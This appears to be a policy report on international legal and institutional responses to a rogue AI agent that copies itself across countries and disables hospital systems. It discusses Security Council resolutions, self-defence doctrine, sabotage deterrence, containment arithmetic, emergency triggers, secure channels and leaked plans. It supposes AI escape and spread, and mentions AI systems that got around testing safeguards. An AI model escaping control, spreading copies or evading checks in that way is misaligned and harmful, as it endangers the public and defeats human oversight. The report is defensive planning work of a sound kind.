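Two UN Security Council resolutions are useful models. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of September 2001, orders states to deny terrorists money and shelter. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, bars states from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires each state to pass laws against such attempts and to control the relevant materials. Both resolutions apply to every state, whereas most Council resolutions deal with one conflict or country.

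A similar resolution on AI could require states to shut down a listed agent, preserve its logs and check who is renting large amounts of computing power. It would need to define its target carefully. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" acting without a state's lawful authority. An AI agent might count as an entity, but the diplomats who wrote this definition in 2004 were thinking of terrorists and smugglers.

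Neither resolution worked within days. President George W. Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 about seven months before the Council adopted it, and states then had six months to report on their progress. Two years after its adoption, about a third of UN members had still not sent a first report. Some lacked the staff, and the resolution invites richer states to help poorer ones comply. A resolution on AI would be more useful if the Council adopted the general duties before a crisis, so that during one it only had to add a particular agent to a list.

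All this depends on avoiding a veto in the Security Council. Russia has vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on Syria, its ally. After the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States had used force unlawfully against Nicaragua, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for it to comply. A permanent member could also veto action against another state that served as a haven, and could certainly do so if it were the haven itself.

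Courts offer little help against most permanent members of the UN Security Council. Only Britain accepts the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance for a broad range of disputes, so the others could mostly refuse to appear. China is also promoting a new principle of "digital sovereignty", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), and might cite it against foreign demands to inspect its data centres. But China has also said that no state should knowingly allow its territory or computers to be used against other states' national security or interests, and critics could quote that statement back to it.

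### Could a rogue AI commit an armed attack?

The UN Charter bans force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that an armed attack is a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. But the United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack.

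Marques notes that several governments judge a cyber operation by whether its results resemble those of a conventional attack. These might include deaths, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that caused many deaths by disabling hospitals could meet that standard, but one that stole computing power to copy itself probably could not, however widely it had spread. The standard does not seem to require proof that anyone intended the harm.

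Whether an armed attack must be attributable to a state is more contentious. On the traditional view, self-defence is available only against a state that carried out the attack or was heavily involved in it, so there would be no right of self-defence against a rogue AI that no state controlled. Tsagourias argues that whether an armed attack has occurred is a question of fact that doesn't depend on who carried it out, and that the victim may defend itself. His argument concerns armed groups, but it would extend naturally to an AI. If thousands of people were dying, most governments would probably adopt the broader view and rely on their lawyers to justify it.

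### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

A state that has suffered an armed attack still needs a justification for using force on the territory of a haven that did not carry it out. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes a controversial doctrine that allows force against a non-state attacker, without the territorial state's consent, if that state is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat.

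The United States invoked the "unwilling or unable" doctrine in September 2014 to justify bombing the Islamic State group in Syria. Canada, Turkey, Australia, Germany, Belgium and Norway also relied on it, explicitly or implicitly, according to Tsagourias. Mexico rejects it because the Charter's article on self-defence doesn't mention it. Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam have also objected. Corten's *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test* (2016) concluded that states as a whole had not accepted the doctrine in the Syrian case, and that a large majority were probably not ready to. RSIL's *The 'unwilling or unable' doctrine and the view from Pakistan* says that it is not yet law and that many states in the Global South contest it.

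The critics are also right on a practical point, which is that the doctrine has no agreed test for when a state is unable or unwilling, so the state that wants to attack decides. In 2012 the legal scholar Ashley Deeks proposed safeguards, which Strasberg and Gherezghiher summarise. Under these, an attacking state should first seek consent, ask the haven to deal with the threat and give it time to respond. It should also assess the haven's real capacity, the seriousness of the threat and the means it plans to use. These conditions are sensible, but in the earlier example of copies doubling every two days, the number of copies would quadruple during four days' notice.

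Any force would also have to be necessary and proportionate. Bombing a data centre is hard to justify if its owner could disconnect it, and it would achieve little if the agent had stored its files elsewhere. Cyber operations would do less damage, but they can still break the law. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* warns that autonomous tools with effects in other countries could violate sovereignty or amount to unlawful force, even when a state uses them defensively. An AI that hunted the agent across foreign networks would raise this problem in almost every country it entered.

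### Deterring dangerous projects with sabotage

States could try to deter one another from building dangerous AI, rather than pursue an agent after its release. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one power tried to build an AI that could dominate the others, they would sabotage the project, perhaps secretly at first, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Each power would hold back because it expected this response. The paper presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist, much like nuclear deterrence, and says that it does not advocate attacks.

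Barnett and Scher think such a regime might arise by default, and cite the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. They add that it would be stable only if each side could see what its rivals were doing and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became too well protected for secret sabotage and cyberattacks to work, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

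Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, finds that threats of punishment only weakly deter attacks on a state's AI projects when the attacker can stay hidden. That makes sabotage tempting, and a state whose data centre failed for no clear reason might punish the wrong rival.

The legal case for striking early is also weak. A state that is only building a powerful AI may not have broken any rule, in which case other states could not lawfully take countermeasures against it. Roscini finds no basis in the UN Charter or in general state practice for using force against an attack that is merely possible.

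Most of MAIM does not apply to an agent that has already spread. It works by threatening a government that is deciding whether to continue a large, visible project. Scattered copies offer no such target, and the agent itself may not respond to threats.

But other states can still deter a haven's government, particularly from giving the agent more machines. If the government moved the agent from a few dozen hijacked servers into a large national data centre, it would create a target that its rivals could find and sabotage. The threat of sabotage might therefore keep a haven small, even if it could not eliminate the haven.

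### One case with two havens

Suppose an agent with its own copy of a model has disabled hospital computers in nine countries, and several patients have died. Nobody knows who released it. Investigators have cleared most of the infected machines they could find, but 40 copies are running in one data centre abroad, and new attacks keep coming from there.

In the first case, the haven is a poor country with two cybersecurity officials. On day 0 the nine governments send it the addresses of the 40 servers and offer to send engineers. The haven now knows about the agent, so it must take reasonable steps to stop it. On day 1 a minister consents in writing, so nobody has to decide whether a rogue AI can commit an armed attack. The data centre's owner cuts the servers' outside connections the same day. The engineers arrive on day 3, copy the disks for investigators and wipe the machines.

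If the ministry does not answer, the nine governments should contact the data centre's owner. They could also ask the foreign network companies that connect the centre to the internet to stop carrying its traffic, which the companies' contracts and national laws may allow. If both fail and more patients are at risk, the governments could delete the copies remotely and plead necessity. They would have a reasonable case, though they might owe the owner compensation. Countermeasures would be harder to justify, because a government with two officials may have done nothing wrong. Bombing the data centre would be disproportionate while gentler methods remained.

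Suppose instead that the haven is a nuclear power with a veto. It receives the same list on day 0, replies that the servers belong to a lawful research project, and refuses inspection. The nine governments have a stronger legal case than before, because this state has been told about the harm and could clearly stop it. If a ministry is supplying the servers, the governments can also object to the ministry's own conduct.

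They have far fewer ways to use that case. Within a week they could restrict chip sales, freeze some state assets and hold a vote in the General Assembly, but the haven would veto any order from the Security Council and might impose sanctions of its own. Remote deletion might be technically possible, but the haven could mistake it for the start of an attack on its military networks, so the nine governments would have to weigh a small risk of war against a limited gain. An armed strike on the 40 servers could lead to nuclear war.

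In the meantime, other states can contain the damage. Under the earlier model's assumptions, if the haven had room for 40 copies of the agent, there would be about 93 more in other countries. Those countries would have to delete about 47 a day, which a permanent team could manage. If the haven had room for 10,000 copies, there would be about 23,300 elsewhere, and the other countries would have to delete nearly 11,700 a day.

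Keeping the haven from expanding is therefore very important, even if its government will not remove the agent. The nine governments could threaten heavier sanctions if the haven gave the agent more machines, and quietly offer to lift the existing sanctions if the attacks stopped. They should not insist on a confession, because a proud government is more likely to delete the copies if it can keep denying they were ever there.

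## Which arrangements would let countries act within days?

Countries could act against a spreading AI agent within days if they had already agreed who may call for action and what each government would then do. Central banks and space agencies have worked this way for years. Several groups have proposed similar arrangements for AI, but the multilateral texts governments adopted by December 2026 were mostly general declarations. Better arrangements would mainly help willing governments act faster. They could limit the harm from a complicit state but probably not make it cooperate.

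### How central banks lent dollars in 2008

In autumn 2008, many banks outside the United States needed dollars to repay their debts but couldn't borrow them. Their central banks could create euros or yen, but not dollars. The US Federal Reserve used swap lines to give foreign central banks dollars in return for their own currencies, with an agreement to reverse the exchange on a fixed date at the same rate, with interest. The foreign central banks lent the dollars to banks and bore the loss if a borrower failed.

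The Federal Reserve opened swap lines with the European and Swiss central banks in December 2007, so the method was ready when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. Three days later the Fed opened lines with the central banks of Japan, Britain and Canada. In mid-October it removed the borrowing limits for four of these five partners, and by the end of the month it had lines with 14 central banks. Borrowing peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008. In October 2013 the Fed and its first five partners made their lines permanent.

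### The space agencies' disaster charter

Since November 2000, space agencies have given free satellite images to countries hit by disasters, under the International Charter on Space and Major Disasters. Individual requests don't need a minister's approval. An authorised official contacts a 24-hour operator, who checks the official's identity. The request then goes to an on-call officer, a role the agencies fill in turn. That officer works out which satellites can photograph the area and asks their owners to do it.

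The International Charter "Space and Major Disasters" has 17 members, including American, Chinese, Russian and Indian agencies. Officials have used it more than 900 times. Turkey's disaster agency used it on the day of the February 2023 earthquakes.

### Why these arrangements are fast

Two cases from earlier sections suggest that having few members, authority granted in advance and staff on duty only partly explains why both can act quickly.

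| Arrangement | Participants | Authority in advance? | Standing staff? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap lines, 2008 | The Fed and up to 14 partners | Yes | Yes | Three new partners within three days of Lehman's collapse |
| Disaster charter | 17 agencies | Yes | Yes | Hours to start work on a request |
| Security Council on Covid-19 | 15 states | Yes | Yes | 153 days to a first resolution |
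| Blocking Conficker's addresses, 2009 | More than 100 registries | Mostly no | Mostly volunteers | Under three weeks |

The better explanation for the fast responses is probably that each central bank, space agency or registry could do its part alone, using something it already controlled. The earlier explanation doesn't fit the Security Council, which had everything it requires and was still slow, or Conficker's opponents, who had almost none of it and still acted quickly. If one space agency refuses a request, the victims get fewer images, but a refusal by one permanent member stops the Council from acting.

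The Fed also had a self-interested reason to help, since the scramble for dollars abroad was pushing up interest rates for American borrowers. The space agencies give up only a few satellite images, and their charter doesn't cover wars. Neither arrangement has had to work against an opponent, and an AI emergency would require some participants to give up much more.

### The main proposals

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Venice to discuss how to enforce limits on dangerous AI. According to the organisers' *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), they wanted national AI safety authorities to commit to incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (signs of danger that trigger agreed precautions). Their recommendations, which Gardels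 reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, also include an international body to bring these authorities together. It might later restrict market access for countries that broke its standards. Futurism noted that the scientists had left open whether the body would belong to the UN.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) focuses on when and how to raise the alarm. It found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on both, and developers to rehearse raising the alarm. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

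The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, gathered 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. Its summary, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (The Future Society, 2026), finds that many organisations have never tested their response plans. It recommends regular drills and emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds. The experts disagreed about how much to require before an incident occurs. Some argued that certain harms are irreversible, others that precautionary rules are speculative and burdensome. That objection is weaker for cross-border plans, because setting up and testing an emergency telephone number is a small burden even if nobody ever needs it.

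In a March 2026 paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments draft agreements now and sign them when a crisis makes signing possible. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had led work on a draft years before other governments were ready to accept it. The paper also proposes teams of experts from allied countries and emergency powers that take effect automatically under set conditions.

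*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on release or further development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* highlights a proposal for international emergency protocols from the World Internet Conference, an organisation close to China's main AI regulator. Governments could use the protocols to suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models.

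China seems to have a more developed domestic plan than the United States. Official Chinese guidance from September 2025 sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers each phase from prevention to recovery. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. The Future Society finds no US federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

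Governments have done little planning, even though it is cheap. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, blames incentives, because everybody shares the benefit of a better response but a few organisations bear the cost. Mengesha suggests that they start by exchanging notes on what each would do if a particular warning appeared, and how it would decide.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

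In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders cited recent AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. By early November, 30 countries and the EU had endorsed the call, according to The Future Society.

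A second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026), followed in Paris that month. Its signatories accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French group CeSIA criticised the text for lacking enforcement power. Shutdown mechanisms would not stop copies running elsewhere.

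Practical preparation is more uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, around 40% had them for emergency response and recovery, and fewer than 30% had them for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises. These figures would not include secret arrangements, such as private contact lists, but those would be of little use to countries left out of them.

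Other fields routinely hold international exercises. In June 2025, more than 70 countries took part in a 36-hour International Atomic Energy Agency exercise that simulated an accident at a Romanian nuclear plant. The AI exercises described earlier each involved a single country or a group of friendly countries. The United States and China had agreed on an incident channel, but neither had announced a joint exercise to test it.

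### The parts of a faster response

Most of the proposals combine some of the same seven parts. Each would save willing governments time, but a complicit state could get around any of them.

| Part | Delay or problem it reduces | What a complicit state could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared triggers | Argument over whether there is an emergency | Deny that anything has happened on its territory |
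| A named convener | Uncertainty about whom to call | Stay away, or attend and stall |
| A standing technical team | Shortage of experts in the first hours | Refuse it entry |
| Protected communications | Lost, intercepted or forged messages | Pass the messages to the attacker |
| Pre-authorised measures | Waiting for legal permission in each country | Sign up and do nothing |
| A core group | Waiting for the slowest government | Remain outside with its hardware |
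| Proof of shutdown | Suspicion that a rival is pretending | Refuse inspection, or hide copies elsewhere |

### Triggers that work before anyone is hurt

The most detailed attempt at a trigger is *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, qualify immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. This idea comes from the International Health Regulations, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Another criterion groups small incidents that share a cause, and might have caught the failed probes of Australian, American and Canadian government websites, each of which looked trivial alone.

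The researchers then tried the criteria on ten cases. Five called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a credible warning that had led to nothing called for neither a response nor an alert. A case involving a misaligned autonomous agent called only for an alert.

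A gang's self-copying agent might meet neither of those two conditions if it runs on an open-weight model, because nobody needs to steal the weights and the developer gave up control of them by publishing them. A plainer trigger would cover this case: an AI agent has installed working copies of itself, without permission, on machines in two countries. Technicians could check that within hours, without knowing who was responsible.

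### A convener and a team on call

A trigger is useful only if somebody can act on it. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the details as sparse. The United States would probably not want a Chinese-led body to run an emergency response, and China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes. The space agencies avoided this kind of quarrel by taking turns. Governments could do the same, with a duty officer who can call a meeting within two hours but cannot give orders.

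Chatham House favours starting the technical team with allies that already share intelligence, and using the institutes' network as a base. That is realistic, but the countries most suspicious of those allies would be the least likely to welcome the team. The team would also need authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China, where officials who can give orders often do not understand the models, and the experts who do often lack that power. Each country could keep both an expert and an official with authority on call.

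Even a team that moves quickly may start too late. Six EU countries activated a joint cyber response team for Ukraine on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion.

### Communications that the threat cannot reach

A response team may lose its email and telephones during a crisis. When the NotPetya malware disabled the shipping company Maersk in 2017, staff fell back on personal phones and WhatsApp. An AI agent could also read messages or forge them. A false order to stand down, in a minister's voice, could do more damage than losing contact altogether. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after fraudsters imitated colleagues on a video call.

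Old methods are well suited to secure communication between governments. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow encrypted messages with random keys that each side delivered through its embassy. Each key was as long as the message, and operators used it only once. No amount of computing power can break such a cipher if the keys stay secret, so it would stay secure even after a mathematical discovery of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Governments could also use code phrases that officials learn in person, and a few satellite phones.

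None of this protects a message typed on an infected computer. If a complicit state belongs to the network, the attacker may also receive the plans as soon as everyone else does. Members would do better to share warnings widely but give the details of an operation only to those carrying it out.

### Measures agreed in advance

The strongest precedent for pre-authorised measures comes from oil policy. On 11 January 1991, with war against Iraq approaching, members of the International Energy Agency agreed on a plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available if fighting disrupted supplies. Because the governments had already negotiated the plan, the agency could activate it on 17 January, within a day of the first air strikes.

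A similar agreement on AI might take effect once two members had confirmed that its trigger had been met. Each government would then order its cloud providers to suspend the listed accounts and preserve their logs. The orders would lapse after 72 hours unless officials renewed them. This is only a sketch, but the measures could be this narrow.

Prior legal authority helps mainly by speeding up the slowest government. Suppose ten governments each need between one and ten days to get legal permission, with any delay in that range equally likely. The average delay is 5.5 days, but the slowest of the ten takes about 9.2 days on average. If prior authority cut every delay to one day, the last government would start about eight days sooner. If copies of the AI doubled every two days, that government would face about one-seventeenth as many when it started.

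Each country would have to change its own law first. Otherwise, its orders might have as uncertain a legal basis as the American order of June 2026. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* also recommends that officials find out in advance what else would stop working if they restricted an AI system that essential services use.

A treaty drafted in advance and held until needed would take effect more slowly than Wilkinson and colleagues seem to hope. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, but it took effect only in January 2019. States can avoid such delays by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally. Syria did so in September 2013, when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. It promised to follow the convention's rules at once, a month before they formally bound it.

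### A core group that starts without the rest

The Fed's swap lines had a small core of permanent partners, and the Fed added others when it needed them. For AI, the most useful core members would be the countries with the most hardware.

In the earlier model of copies spreading between countries, an early start by even one or two countries greatly limits the number of copies. The model starts with 10,000 copies, 75% of them in the United States and 15% in China, and the total grows by 35% a day. If every government waits three days for a general agreement, the total reaches about 24,600. If the United States and China delete half their copies each day while the others negotiate, the total falls to about 8,000. If the United States does this alone, the total rises to about 10,800.

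After the third day the total starts to rise even with both countries taking part, because the copies elsewhere keep multiplying. A core group can therefore give other countries a few more days to join, but cannot replace them. The real distribution of copies could also be quite different, especially if the agent ran on cheap consumer devices.

The core should publish simple conditions for joining, such as naming a contact and reporting deletions. Publishing them would show a hesitant government that others had already committed, and would make the group look less like an alliance against outsiders. A complicit state will still call it one, and might persuade others if the United States leads the group.

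### Proving to a rival that a shutdown has happened

Two rivals may each be willing to shut down infected data centres but fear that the other will only pretend to. The Venice scientists wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research into ways for rivals to check each other's claims without exposing secrets, such as independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. In September 2026 The Future Society proposed that countries outside the US-China race develop such tools, which might make both sides more willing to trust the tools.

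Showing that a whole data centre is off is fairly easy. Inspectors can measure its electricity supply, and satellites can detect the heat from its cooling systems. Neither method reveals a model's weights, which China is unwilling to expose. Showing that only a few servers are off is much harder. A server with eight powerful AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so switching off forty of them would reduce demand by 0.4 megawatts. In a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, ordinary variation would hide that 0.4% change.

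No inspection can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a file. Syria had shipped out all the chemical weapons material it had declared by June 2014, under international supervision, but inspectors later concluded that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in March 2017. Checks on an AI shutdown would likewise mostly cover the places that a state chose to declare, so they would help an honest government clear itself more than they would help catch a complicit one.

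### False alarms

Emergencies are rare, so even a good trigger will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose governments review 1,000 suspicious incidents a year, of which two are real emergencies. A trigger that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce about 22 alarms, of which only about one in twelve will be genuine. If each alarm shut down a cloud region, governments would soon abandon the system.

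The best approach is to keep the first response to an alarm small. It could be a call to the duty officer and an order to save logs, while a team spends six hours checking the alarm. If the team dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, nearly half of those that remain will be genuine. However, the extra check lowers the share of real emergencies that get through from 90% to 81%, and at the earlier doubling rate there are 9% more copies by the time it ends.

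Containment measures can also cause harm themselves. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand. This is a reason to try a measure on a few machines first and to be wary of fully automatic measures.

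A trigger that stays on permanently is also a problem. Gomez and colleagues point out that this would happen if a trigger responded to the mere existence of harms that are always present in many countries. They suggest responding to an abnormal change in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud. Attempts by AI agents to break into servers may soon need this kind of trigger.

### Emergency powers used for censorship or advantage

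A government that can order providers to cut off an AI agent might use the same power against a newspaper or a foreign competitor. Emergency powers also tend to outlast their purpose. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, used it within weeks to put 24 climate activists under house arrest, and kept it in place for almost two years.

The fear of commercial or strategic advantage has grown since the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that prominent critics thought the decision had hurt the United States itself by pushing allies away, and that allies began to discuss a future without assured access to the best AI. American and European cyber specialists still trusted each other because they had worked together for years. The 2008 financial rescue succeeded,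 but Chatham House notes that critics thought it had entrenched the power of technocrats and financial regulators.

Wilkinson and colleagues would put emergency powers under judicial limits and strict transparency rules. A short list of permitted measures would also help. An agreement could cover running copies of a named agent but exclude websites, messaging services and national internet connections. It could also require a second government to confirm the evidence and both governments to publish it afterwards.

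These limits would not stop a government that wants to censor, because it can usually do so under its own laws, but the agreement should at least not give it a better excuse. The limits also would not have prevented the American order of June, since the United States acted alone. But a government that had promised to consult its partners first would face greater consequences for surprising them.

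### Smaller states left outside

A fast core group will make decisions that affect countries outside it. In 2008 the Fed opened swap lines with Denmark, Norway and Sweden but turned down Iceland, whose banks collapsed that October. A core group responding to an AI threat might similarly protect its own members' hospitals first. The World Internet Conference found that poorer countries were much less prepared than rich ones, although only three of the 24 countries it assessed were in its lower-income groups.

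The disaster charter offers a partial solution. Since 2012, any country's disaster authority has been able to register and request satellite images, even if the country has no satellites of its own. An AI response team could accept requests from any country on the same terms. Chatham House proposes regional crisis hubs and shared laboratories for countries that cannot afford their own. It also points out that middle-sized states can offer neutral meeting places and control important parts of the supply chain.

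Equal access to help does not give countries an equal say in decisions, and the larger powers would probably not offer more than access. They still have a practical reason to be generous. A country that can't cope could become a safe haven, and quick help makes that less likely.

### Plans that leak

If governments write down how they would stop a rogue agent, the agent or its operators may read the plan. Anything on the public internet may also end up in the training data of future models. Conficker's author adapted within four days of the defenders' announcement, and a capable AI could adapt much faster.

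Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works and kept only the key secret. Much of an AI response plan could likewise work even if the agent knew about it. An agent on a rented server can't do much about a suspended account or a disconnected cable, even if it has read the plan. It could move beforehand, but moving takes time and may expose it. Governments should still keep some information offline and share it with as few people as possible, including lists of machines, code phrases and newly discovered flaws in the agent.

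Some openness is useful, because a rival that knows the plan is less likely to mistake it for an attack. If Beijing already knew that Washington would isolate certain data centres after a particular alarm, it would be less alarmed to see them go offline. Mengesha's exchange of notes would serve this purpose. A complicit state would also learn from the notes, mainly which measures to expect and roughly how soon. That seems acceptable for measures that work even when the other side knows about them, and a good reason to leave out measures that don't.
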